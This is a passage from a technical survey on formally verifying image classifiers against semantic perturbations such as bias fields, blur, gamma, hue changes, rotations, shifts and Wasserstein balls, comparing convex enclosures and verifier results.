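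In *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues multiply each pixel by a bias field, which is a polynomial in the pixel's position. In a picture with n rows and m columns, the multiplier for the pixel in row i and column j is the sum of aₜₛ(i/n)ᵗ(j/m)ˢ over all exponents t and s from 0 up to the order of the field. The adversary chooses the coefficients aₜₛ. Since the positions and the picture are fixed, the new image is linear in the coefficients, so a box of coefficients gives a zonotope of images. A third-order field has 16 coefficients, whatever the size of the picture. According to the abstract, the method can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU units, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MRI scans.

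*Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) uses such fields for certified training. The constant coefficient ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 ranges from −ε/15 to ε/15. The paper gives ε as a whole number from 1 to 40 without a unit, almost certainly as a percentage. If ε were literally 1, the adversary could turn every picture black by multiplying it by zero, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart.

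These ranges allow the brightness to change more at some corners of a picture than at others. At the corner where i/n and j/m are both 1, all 16 terms count fully, and the brightness can change by up to 2ε. Near the opposite corner only the constant term matters, so the limit is about ε. Turning the picture upside down would therefore change which images the adversary can produce.

Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks with two methods. Both use linear bound propagation for the final bound, but they find the ranges of the hidden units differently. The first uses interval bound propagation, which they prove gives the same bounds for a plain brightness change as for an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. The second bounds each unit by linear functions of the coefficients. The table shows the percentage of test pictures they certified. The CIFAR-10 network has about 62,000 ReLU units, and the MRI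 network sorts brain scans into four classes.

| ε (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, linear functions | MRI, ordinary training | MRI, intervals | MRI, linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 41.2 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 | 17.4 | 92.1 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 70.2 | 1.4 | 71.2 | 94.0 |
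| 40 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 96.6 |

The zeros for ordinary training don't show that those networks fail, because the verifier is incomplete. Comparing training with linear functions to training with intervals is more informative. At ε = 40, the CIFAR-10 network trained with linear functions classified 76.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 46.3% for the one trained with intervals and 82.9% for the one trained ordinarily.

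Training with linear functions took eight to nine times as long as ordinary training on this network. The training time rises with the number of inputs, since every bound stores a weight for each of them. This is practical with 16 coefficients but would be very slow with the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

The ranges in the table are realistic for MRI. According to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025), brightness commonly varies by 10–20% across a scan. The limits above let the field differ by at most ε between any two pixels, so this variation corresponds to an ε of roughly 10 to 20. At those values, training with linear functions certified at least 94% of the scans.

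Other definitions of a bias field are not linear. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) starts from a grid of control values, interpolates smoothly between them and takes the exponential of the result. The exponential keeps the field positive, but it makes the set of possible fields non-convex. Suppose one control value multiplies the first pixel by r and the second by r². For r = 1 and r = 1.2, the factors are (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.44), with a midpoint of (1.1, 1.22). This midpoint is not in the set, because a first factor of 1.1 requires a second factor of 1.21.

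Whether the set is exactly convex depends on the order of the two steps. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* also describes a version that takes the exponential of each control value first and then interpolates linearly. If each control value ranges over an interval, this version gives an exactly convex set, because each exponential also ranges over an interval and the rest is linear.

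### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and applying the kernel at every position is called convolution. The blurred image is linear in the weights, so a convex set of kernels gives a convex set of images.

Camera shake shows why blends of kernels make physical sense. While the shutter is open, the picture slides across the sensor, which adds up the light. Each kernel weight is the share of the exposure that the picture spends at one offset. If the camera shakes for half of the exposure and stays still for the other half, the result is an equal blend of the blurred and sharp pictures.

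*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses a strength z to move from a kernel that changes nothing, at z = 0, to a chosen blur kernel, at z = 1. For a diagonal motion blur over three pixels, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours each get z/3. A pixel of 0.9 with diagonal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6 then becomes 0.9 − 0.3z. Brückner and Lomuscio build the front layer for a given picture by convolving the picture once with the constant part of the kernel and once with the part that multiplies z.

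They tested this on several networks, including a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. For each strength, the table gives the number of pictures, out of 50 classified correctly, on which they proved the network robust at all strengths up to that one.

| Change | 3×3 kernel, strength up to 0.2 | 3×3, up to 1 | 9×9, up to 0.2 | 9×9, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (plain average) | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
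| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 47 | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 46 | 42 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 46 | 35 | 45 | 21 |

The verifier found a counterexample for each of the remaining pictures, so it decided every case. It can do this for such a large network because the perturbation set is a line segment, which it can keep cutting into shorter pieces. On three MNIST networks, the direction of motion mattered a lot. With a 9×9 kernel at strengths up to 1, Brückner and Lomuscio verified 36 of 45 cases for motion at 90° but only 13 at 135°.

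Sharpening does much less harm than blurring. They attribute this to the information that blurring removes. A sharpening kernel has negative weights, so it can push pixels out of their valid range. The front layer passes these values to the network unchanged, whereas real software would clip them.

They also tried an earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, that covers all kernels of a given size whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. It finds the lowest and highest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets each pixel vary between them independently of the others, which gives a box. They could verify nothing with this box on any of the networks, even with 3×3 kernels. The verifier found counterexamples in the box for almost every picture, but these may not be blurs of the original, because the box allows one pixel to take its darkest neighbour's value while the next takes its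 brightest neighbour's.

The box is unnecessary, because the set of all such kernels is a simplex. For 3×3 kernels it has nine corners. Each corner puts all the weight on one cell, which shifts the picture by at most one pixel in each direction. Apart from effects at the edges, the set of blurred pictures is exactly the convex hull of nine shifted copies, and a front layer with nine weights describes it. This set has at most eight dimensions, compared with up to 3,072 for the box. A proof over it would still have to cover the shifted copies, so a network has to meet a stricter requirement than for the single-strength blurs.

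Varying the width of a blur, rather than its strength, doesn't give a convex set. Take a white dot in a row of five pixels, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Motion blur over five pixels turns it into (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A convex set containing both rows would also contain their midpoint, (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), but motion blur over three pixels gives (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Varying the width of a Gaussian blur doesn't give a convex set either.

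Real pictures often have both blur and noise. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* proposes a method that covers a continuous range of convolutions combined with independent changes to the pixels. The set of possible images is convex if the noise is added after the blur, because it is then a sum of two convex sets. If the noise is added first, the kernel multiplies it, so the image is no longer jointly linear in the kernel and the noise.

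### Clipping

Resetting values above 1 to 1 can bend the path of a brightness change, as it did for the image (0.95, 0.5) earlier. If the adversary can brighten (0.5, 0.9) by up to 0.5, the path goes from (0.5, 0.9) to (0.6, 1) and then to (1, 1). The path is not convex because it doesn't contain (0.75, 0.95), the midpoint of its ends.

Leaving the clipping out of the specification is unsafe. The unclipped path contains (0.8, 1.2) but not (0.8, 1), the image the network would actually receive, so a proof on the unclipped path does not cover that image.

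The convex hull of the clipped path is a triangle with an area of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the smallest box. A verifier may not need either shape. With brightness as the only control, each colour value causes at most one bend, so the path for a CIFAR-10 picture has at most 3,073 straight pieces, which the verifier can check one by one. With more controls the number of pieces grows quickly, so it is easier to put the clipping into the network with ReLUs, as Henriksen and Lomuscio do for bias fields. This loosens the verifier's bounds, because it has to approximate the extra ReLUs.

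### Gamma, camera response and hue

Gamma correction raises each pixel to a power γ, which stretches some parts of the brightness range and compresses others. For the image (0.25, 0.81), γ = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.9), and γ = 1 leaves the image unchanged. No γ gives the midpoint of these two results, (0.375, 0.855), so the set of corrected versions of this image is not convex. The first pixel equals 0.375 when γ is about 0.7075, but the second is then 0.8615, which is 0.0065 too high. That difference is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture.

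The curve is nearly straight, so a narrow set can enclose it. As a function of γ, each pixel's value lies on or below the straight line between its end values. In this example, it falls below the line by at most 0.0215 for the first pixel and 0.0012 for the second. Adding a small box with these side lengths to the straight segment gives a zonotope that contains the curve and has about a tenth of the area of the smallest box around the curve. Splitting the range of γ narrows the enclosure further.

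A camera's response curve converts the light at each pixel into a stored value. Even a fixed curve can turn a convex set of lighting changes into a non-convex set of stored images. Suppose the stored value is the square root of the light, two pixels receive light (0.04, 0.36), and a dimmable lamp adds (0.6, 0.28) at full strength. The stored image is (0.2, 0.6) with the lamp off and (0.8, 0.8) at full strength, and the midpoint of these is (0.5, 0.7). No lamp setting produces that midpoint, because the first pixel is 0.5 only when the lamp is at 35% strength, and the second pixel is then about 0.677.

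Some lighting changes still produce convex sets of stored images. Dimming all the light by a factor s multiplies every stored value by √s, so the images still lie on a straight line. A box of light values also becomes a box of stored values.

Hue changes move colours around the colour wheel. In the HSV (hue, saturation, value) system, changing a pixel's hue from red to green takes it from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The midpoint of the straight line between these colours is a dark yellow, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), but the hue change passes through a bright yellow, (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), instead.

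As the hue shifts, each pixel's colour follows a path made of straight pieces, because only one of its red, green and blue values changes within each sixth of the colour wheel. If the shift is small enough that no pixel crosses into another sixth, the set of possible images is exactly a line segment. Pure red lies on a boundary between two sixths, so its path bends there if the hue can shift in both directions.

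Some software instead rotates the colours by an angle θ around the grey axis. The result is a fixed image plus cos θ times a second image and sin θ times a third. For angles up to 10 degrees either way, cos θ stays between 0.985 and 1 and sin θ between −0.174 and 0.174. Letting cos θ and sin θ vary independently within these ranges gives a zonotope with only two parameters for the whole image.

The table below lists these changes. Unless it says otherwise, it assumes that no pixel needs clipping.

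| Change | Formula | Exactly convex? | Enclosure if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | ax + b | Yes | – |
| Brightening of bright pixels | Any value from x up to 1 for pixels above 1 − δ | Yes, a box | – |
| White balance | One factor per colour | Yes | – |
| Saturation | Fade between x and its grey version | Yes | – |
| Uniform fog | (1 − t)x + tc | Yes | – |
| Fog that depends on distance d | uᵈx + (1 − uᵈ)c | No | Linear bounds in u for each pixel |
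| Fixed lamps of varying strength | Background + s₁L₁ + … + sₖLₖ | Yes | – |
| One moving lamp | Depends on the angle to each surface | No | Several lamps that share its strength |
| Polynomial bias field | x times a polynomial in position | Yes | – |
| Exponential of an interpolated field | x·exp(B(c)) | No | Linear bounds in c for each pixel |
| Blur of varying strength | (1 − z)x + z(blurred x) | Yes | – |
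| Blur of varying width | x convolved with a kernel of width σ | No | All non-negative kernels of the largest size with sum 1 |
| Brightening with clipping | min(1, x + t) | No, if a pixel reaches 1 partway | Triangle or box; ReLUs represent it exactly |
| Gamma | x^γ | No | Segment plus a small box |
| Lighting after a camera's response curve | f(light) | Only in special cases, such as a box | Linear bounds on f for each pixel |
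| Hue in HSV | One colour value changes at a time | Only if no pixel crosses into another sixth of the wheel | Box, or one segment per straight piece |
| Hue as a rotation | p + q cos θ + r sin θ | No | Box for cos θ and sin θ |

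## Why are rotations and shifts not convex, and how are they enclosed?

Shifts and rotations move a picture's contents to other pixels, whereas brightness, fog and blur change pixel values in place. Averaging two images of an object in different positions gives two faint copies of it rather than one copy halfway between them, so the set of shifted or rotated images is rarely convex.

### Shifts

A row of three pixels with a white dot in the first can be written as (1, 0, 0). Shifting it by two places gives (0, 0, 1). The midpoint of these two images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has a grey dot at each end. No shift of the original produces this image, so the set of shifted images isn't convex.

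Shifts of at most one pixel, in one direction along one axis, are an exception when software interpolates linearly, as it usually does. A shift by t, with t between 0 and 1, then gives (1 − t) times the original plus t times the copy shifted by one pixel, so the dot becomes (1 − t, t, 0). These shifts trace a straight segment, which is exactly convex.

Longer shifts bend the path at every whole pixel. The dot's path goes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1). If the adversary may shift both left and right, the path also bends at the original image. A verifier can still check the straight pieces one at a time.

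A small shear is exactly convex for the same reason. Shearing by a factor m slides each row sideways by m times its height above the centre. In a picture with 64 rows, the outermost rows are 31.5 pixels from the centre, so no row slides by more than a pixel when m is between 0 and about 0.032. In that range, every pixel is a linear function of m.

Diagonal shifts are not convex even within one pixel. Let A be the original, B the copy shifted right by one pixel, C the copy shifted up and D the copy shifted both ways. A shift by s to the right and t upwards gives

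(1 − s)(1 − t)A + s(1 − t)B + (1 − s)tC + stD.

The weights of A and D always have the same product as the weights of B and C. The midpoint of A and D breaks this rule, because its weights for A and D multiply to 1/4, while its weights for B and C multiply to 0. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the four copies.

If the adversary can shift the picture by up to one pixel in every direction, the hull consists of all the non-negative 3×3 blurs described earlier, apart from effects at the edges, so a proof on the hull also has to cover those blurs. For shifts of up to two pixels, the hull contains all the 5×5 blurs. Cutting this two-pixel range into sixteen unit squares gives sixteen smaller hulls, each built from four shifted copies of the picture, which leave out most of these blurs.

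### How a rotated pixel gets its value

To rotate a picture by an angle θ, software works backwards from each pixel of the new picture:

1. It rotates the pixel's position by −θ to find the place in the original that the content comes from. A pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, reads from (i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).
2. This place usually lies between four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation averages the four, with more weight on the nearer ones.

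Suppose the only white pixel is two places to the right of the centre. After a rotation by an angle θ of up to 30 degrees either way, the value at that position is (2 cos θ − 1)(1 − 2|sin θ|). It is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.633 at 10, 0.278 at 20 and 0 at 30.

The sine, the cosine and their product make this curve non-linear. It also has a sharp peak at 0 degrees and corners at -30 and 30 degrees. As Batten and colleagues explain, interpolation is continuous everywhere but may not be smooth where the reading position crosses from one group of four pixels into another. For a pixel far from the centre, the reading position crosses many such borders during a large rotation, so the pixel's curve can have many corners.

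The rotated images don't form a convex set either. A rotation by 90 degrees puts the white pixel two places above the centre, and the midpoint between this image and the original has two grey pixels. The right-hand position is black at rotations above 30 degrees, and the upper position is black at rotations up to 60 degrees, so at least one of the two is black in every rotated image.

Scaling follows the same two steps with a different backward map, as do compositions of these changes, so the methods below apply to all of them.

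### An interval for each pixel

The simplest enclosure is the smallest box around the images, which lets each pixel vary independently even though a single angle controls them all. Even when the dot shifts by at most one pixel and the true set is the segment (1 − t, t, 0), the box also contains (0, 0, 0), which has no dot, and (1, 1, 0), which has two.

Computing the intervals step by step makes them looser still, because interval arithmetic bounds the cosine, the sine, the position and the interpolation weights in turn and treats the inputs to each step as unrelated. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) reports that a verifier using such bounds proved robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction for only 7.1% of the MNIST digits that the network classified correctly.

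### A pair of linear bounds

Their own system, DeepG, bounds each pixel between two linear functions of the parameters. For a rotation, this means finding numbers such that

aθ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ a′θ + b′

for every allowed angle θ. Each pixel has its own four numbers, but all pixels share the same θ. The enclosure contains every image that satisfies these inequalities for at least one allowed angle. It is convex because the pairs of angle and image form a polytope, and dropping the angle is a linear map. For the one-pixel shift of the dot, the bounds can equal 1 − t and t, and the enclosure is exact.

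The verifier first bounds the margin by a linear function of the pixels, as usual. It then substitutes the bounds on the pixels, which leaves a linear function of the angle. The minimum of that function is at one end of the range of angles.

DeepG finds the lower bound for a pixel in three steps, and the upper bound in the same way. In an example that Balunović and colleagues work through, the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians:

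1. It samples some angles and computes the pixel's value at each. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays on or below these points and is as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
2. It bounds how far the line rises above the true curve between the samples. The line is certainly too high at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07, brighter than white. The search stops once its answer is within 0.02 of the largest excess, and here it finds 0.08.
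3. It lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02. The bound 0.97 − 0.9φ is then valid at every angle in the range.

The second step uses a Lipschitz constant L for the excess as a function of the angle. On a piece of the range with width h, the excess is at most its value at the centre plus Lh/2. DeepG repeatedly splits the piece where this bound is highest, until no piece can contain an excess much larger than those already found.

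Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples the bounds come as close as desired to the best possible linear ones, apart from the tolerance in the second step. In practice, few samples are enough. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 gave bounds in 1.2 seconds that led to proofs for 96.5% of the images. Using 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance raised this to 98.2%, but computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds.

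Treating the whole transformation as one function certifies many more images than relaxing each arithmetic operation separately. Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG, which takes the first approach, with a method they built that uses a linear relaxation for each operation. Against shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of the images, the per-operation method certified 14%, and intervals certified none. Some other tools use randomised smoothing. Others write the transformation as network layers, as Semantify-NN does according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025).

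### Piecewise linear bounds

One line above the curve and one below can fit it poorly. In the rotation example, the white pixel is 1 at 0 degrees and 0 at 30 degrees in either direction. The upper line must be at least 1 in the middle, and the lower line can't exceed 0 at either end. The average gap between them is therefore at least 1, so the linear bounds are no tighter than the interval from 0 to 1.

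Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side, taking the smallest of the upper lines as the upper bound and the largest of the lower lines as the lower bound. The images that satisfy these bounds still form a convex set, because each extra line adds a linear inequality. In the example, two upper lines that slope down from the peak to 0 at each end halve the average gap to 0.5.

Those two lines and the horizontal axis enclose a triangle, which is the convex hull of the pixel's curve plotted against the angle. In general, the enclosure approaches the curve's convex hull as the number of lines grows. Two lines work best for a curve with a single sharp peak, but on a curve with many corners they have to flatten towards a single line to stay valid.

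The hulls of the individual pixels' curves can still allow much more than the hull of the set of images. Suppose the dot (1, 0, 0) can shift by up to two places. At a shift of one place, the hulls allow any value from 0 to 0.5 for the first and third pixels, and from 0 to 1 for the second. The enclosure therefore contains the black image (0, 0, 0), which the true hull excludes because its three values always sum to one. If the task is to tell a dot from an empty row, no network can give a useful answer on this enclosure, however many lines the bounds have.

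The table gives Batten and colleagues' 2024 results as percentages of the correctly classified images. "DeepG" uses its original verifier, based on linear bound propagation. The last two columns use VENUS, a complete verifier that solves linear programs with yes-or-no variables.

| Change | DeepG | Linear bounds in VENUS | Piecewise linear bounds in VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
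| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shear up to 2% | 54.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the verifier. Switching from DeepG to linear bounds in VENUS added 10.8 percentage points, while the piecewise bounds added only one more point. Both experiments split the parameter range into parts, and the curves are already nearly straight on each part.

The piecewise bounds matter more without this division. With only two lines per bound, they raised the share of images certified against a 10-degree rotation from 20% to 48% on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The share rose from 18% to 50% for shearing, from 0% to 32% for shifts and from 0% to 10% for scaling. VENUS also finished the rotation queries sooner, averaging 1,044 seconds instead of 1,447, because the tighter set saved more work than the extra lines added.

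As with the hull of the plus sign, a complete verifier can report errors that the adversary can't cause. On a two-layer network, VENUS proved 20% of the shear queries with linear bounds and 26% with piecewise bounds, and reported counterexamples for the rest. Both enclosures contain every real sheared picture, so if both runs used the same images, some of the counterexamples found with linear bounds can't have been real sheared pictures.

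### Splitting the range of angles

The other way to tighten an enclosure is to cut the range of angles into pieces and run the verifier on each. As with the two arms of the plus sign, several convex pieces can fit the true images more closely than one convex set. In the example with the white pixel, cutting the range at 0 degrees leaves two nearly straight curves. Bounding each curve with one line above and one below gives an average gap of about 0.05, a tenth of the gap with piecewise bounds on the whole range.

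Splitting a range into pieces requires a separate verifier run for each piece. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees, split into one-degree pieces, need 60 runs. If the adversary also controls a scale and a shear, each with 60 pieces, the verifier needs 216,000 runs. Batten and colleagues therefore prefer one tight enclosure and one run of an accurate but slow verifier. The opposite strategy is to use a verifier fast enough to run thousands of times.

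Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, took the second route. Their program, Super-DeepG, computes essentially the same linear bounds as DeepG but replaces the slow searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once:

- The best line below the sampled points must touch at least one of them, since otherwise one could raise it. For each sample, the other points limit the slopes of the lines through it, and the best slope is at one end of the allowed range. Super-DeepG tries every sample and keeps the best line.
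- To correct the line, it divides the range into equal pieces and applies the Lipschitz limit to all of them together, whereas DeepG refines one piece at a time.

The network correctly classified 98 of the first 100 MNIST test digits, and Super-DeepG certified all 98 against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It split this range into one-degree pieces and took 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG certified the same number in 210.72 seconds. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65 of the 74 correctly classified images. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.58.

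These ratios reflect the hardware as well as the method, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor that Cohen and colleagues describe as slower than the one originally used. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) timed DeepG at 78 seconds per picture on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, though possibly with different settings. By that figure, Super-DeepG is about ten times as fast as DeepG, rather than 315 times.

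Piecewise bounds are still better when the pieces are large. With six-degree pieces, the piecewise method certified 91 of the 98 digits and Super-DeepG certified 86. With one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified all 98 in 0.40 seconds, while the published time for the piecewise method was 28.3 seconds. Cohen and colleagues could not run the piecewise program, so these times come from different machines. In their tests, smaller pieces helped far more than extra samples or finer corrections, and using more than ten samples per piece brought no significant gain.

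Splitting helps even when the enclosure is exact, because a smaller range of inputs also narrows the range of every ReLU. For example, shears of up to 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, form two straight segments per picture, but Cohen and colleagues still cut the range into much smaller pieces to certify their networks.

Super-DeepG also certified 18 of 100 Tiny ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network without geometric training. This took 3.73 seconds per picture, with the range of rotations split into pieces of 0.02 degrees.

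### Camera motion

No combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting reproduces how a picture changes when the camera turns. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the piecewise bounds to homographies, which cover this case. A homography maps one view of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, to another. Its backward map divides one function of the position by another, because distant points move less than near ones when the camera travels. When the camera only turns, the formula holds for scenes of any shape.

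Suppose the focal length is 100 pixels and the camera turns sideways by 5 degrees. A point at the centre of the picture then moves by 8.7 pixels, and one 50 pixels further in the direction of movement moves by 11.4. The picture stretches as it moves, and each pixel's curve bends more than under a plain shift.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images each. On MNIST, the share of images they certified against a sideways turn fell as the range grew, from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. They bounded each range without splitting it, so part of this decline probably comes from the enclosure rather than the network. On traffic-sign networks, they certified no image against any of the six camera movements they tried, though many of these runs timed out.

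They also tested a network that detects for pilots whether a runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images against camera movements of 10 centimetres, but only 1% against turns of 1 degree. The network had not been trained to be robust.

A moving camera also brings into view scenery that the original photograph doesn't contain, so the specification has to define what fills the gap. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels, so part of the measured weakness came from the black borders.

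### Training for geometric certificates

The training method also affects how much a verifier can prove about a network. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways, then tried to certify it against shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. After ordinary training, DeepG certified 12.0% of the images. Training on randomly shifted digits raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial training against small pixel changes raised it to 77.0%. The adversarial training helps because the looseness of the enclosure has the same effect on verification as noise in the pixels.

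Yang and colleagues used the verifier during training, a method they call certified geometric training. DeepG was far too slow for this, so they returned to one interval per pixel and found a way to compute the intervals for a whole batch of pictures on a graphics card. The backward map and the interpolation weights depend only on the angle and the size of the picture, so their program computes them once and reuses them for every picture. It also stores only the non-zero weights, typically fewer than 1% of the total.

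Intervals are tight enough only on small pieces of the range, and going through all the pieces at every training step would be too slow. Each step therefore works as follows:

1. It picks a random angle θ from the full range.
2. It computes the ordinary loss on the picture rotated by θ.
3. It encloses all rotations between θ − ν and θ + ν, where ν is small, in a box and computes an upper bound on the loss over this box.
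4. It trains on a weighted average of the two losses.

Over many steps, the random angles cover the whole range. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues certified 94.2% of all 10,000 test digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees. DeepG had certified 86 of the 100 digits it was tried on, using a network trained on rotated digits and adversarial pixel changes. For combined changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness, certified geometric training reached 92.6%, compared with 34%.

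The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the certified share was about the same (63.2% and 65%), but the new network classified 80.5% of the unaltered images correctly instead of 71.2%. These figures count all test images, including misclassified ones, so they are lower than DeepG's own figures for the same networks.

Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road, which could be rotated by up to 2 degrees. The certified range of steering angles was 5.43 degrees wide on average for their network, whereas for an ordinary network it covered almost everything between −90 and 90 degrees. Their training also reduced the mean error on unaltered photographs from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. Dropout, a common training technique, reduced it to 4.85 degrees but did not give useful certificates.

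The fast verifier depends on this training. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues found that the fast verifier certified no more than 23% of the pictures against 10-degree rotations, even when it split the range of angles into pieces of two millionths of a degree and took 443 seconds per picture. Super-DeepG certified 65% with pieces of one degree. In exact arithmetic, the fast verifier could certify those pictures too with small enough pieces, so rounding errors may be part of the problem.

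### Moving each pixel separately

Rotations and shifts move all pixels by one rule. An adversary might instead bend a picture slightly in different places, as a wrinkle in a printed sign does. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) describe this with a displacement field, which assigns each pixel a small vector. The pixel takes the interpolated value at the point its vector leads to.

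The adversary can use no arrow longer than δ, and the arrows of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in each coordinate. If γ = 0, all arrows are equal, so the field is a plain shift.

The fields that satisfy both limits form a convex set, but the pictures they produce usually don't. If there is no limit on γ, the perturbation set of a greyscale picture is exactly convex. The adversary can then choose each pixel's arrow independently, and the pixel's value ranges over an interval as the tip moves, so the possible pictures fill a box. This adversary is powerful enough to visibly scramble a picture even when δ is one pixel. In colour the set is no longer a box, because the three colour values of a pixel share an arrow.

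A limit on γ rules out the scrambled pictures, but a box can't express it. Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel by linear functions of its arrow and give the verifier the limits on the arrows as well. In their example, two neighbouring pixels x₀ and x₁ have the values 0 and 0.5, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. The verifier has to show that x₁ − x₀ − 0.125 is positive:

- The box allows x₀ up to 0.25 and x₁ down to 0.25. The lowest value is −0.125, and the proof fails.
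- Let v and w be the horizontal parts of the two arrows. The linear bounds x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w give a lower bound of 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v. If v and w vary separately between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is again −0.125.
- If v and w may also differ by at most 0.25, the minimum is 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

Ruoss and colleagues advise against using displacement fields for rotations alone, partly because pixels far from the centre move a long way. A rotation by 5 degrees moves the corners of an MNIST digit by about 1.7 pixels. They also say that rotations need a large γ because of how pixels move near the centre, but this seems wrong. A rotation's displacements change steadily with position, and those of neighbouring pixels differ by at most sin θ in each coordinate, or 0.087 pixels at 5 degrees. The large displacements are reason enough, because with δ = 1.7 the field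 can also bend the picture in ways that no rotation does.

### The Wasserstein ball

Another approach measures the work needed to rearrange the light in one picture to produce another. Moving an amount m of light over a distance d takes m × d units of work. The Wasserstein distance between two pictures with the same total brightness is the least work needed to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every picture within Wasserstein distance ε of the original.

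The Wasserstein distance measures the size of a shift better than the usual norms do. It is 1 when the dot (1, 0, 0) moves one place and 2 when it moves two places, while the ℓ2 distance is √2 in both cases. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that for common changes to real pictures, the Wasserstein distance also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while the ℓ2 distance did not.

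Unlike the set of shifts, the Wasserstein ball is convex. Suppose one plan for moving the light turns the original into u, and another turns it into v. Carrying out half of each plan produces the midpoint of u and v, and its total movement (amount of light times distance) is the average of the two plans' totals. So if u and v are in the ball, their midpoint is too, and the same holds for any other blend. The ball therefore contains small shifts and the double images between them. With a radius of 1, the ball around (1, 0, 0) contains the shifted dot (0, 1, 0) and the double image (0.5, 0, 0.5), but not (0, 0, 1).

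Its support function is easy to compute. Let xᵢ be the light at pixel i of the original, and let dᵢⱼ be the distance from pixel i to pixel j. The largest value of w·z on the ball is the minimum, over all μ ≥ 0, of

με + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ (wⱼ − μdᵢⱼ).

Here μ sets the penalty for moving light. For a given μ, all the light from a pixel goes to the place where the weight minus the penalty is highest, so the program only has to search for the best μ. For the dot, with w = (0, 0, 1) and ε = 1, the best μ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5, which the double image attains.

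Finding the nearest point in the ball is harder, and projected gradient attacks must do it at every step. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) presents an approximate method that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix of transport amounts. According to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), this method returns points well inside the ball, so attacks that rely on it use only part of the perturbation they are allowed.

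The radius limits the total work, not how far any one part of the picture moves. Moving a tenth of the light by ten pixels takes as much work as shifting the whole picture by one pixel. An adversary allowed that much work could erase a small stroke of a handwritten digit and redraw it elsewhere, which may change what the digit is.

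## What if the set is convex only in the parameters, or has to be learned from examples?

A range of rotation angles is an interval, however complicated the rotated images are. A verifier can therefore take the interval as its input set and treat the rotation as part of the program under test. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = {g(p, x) : p in P},

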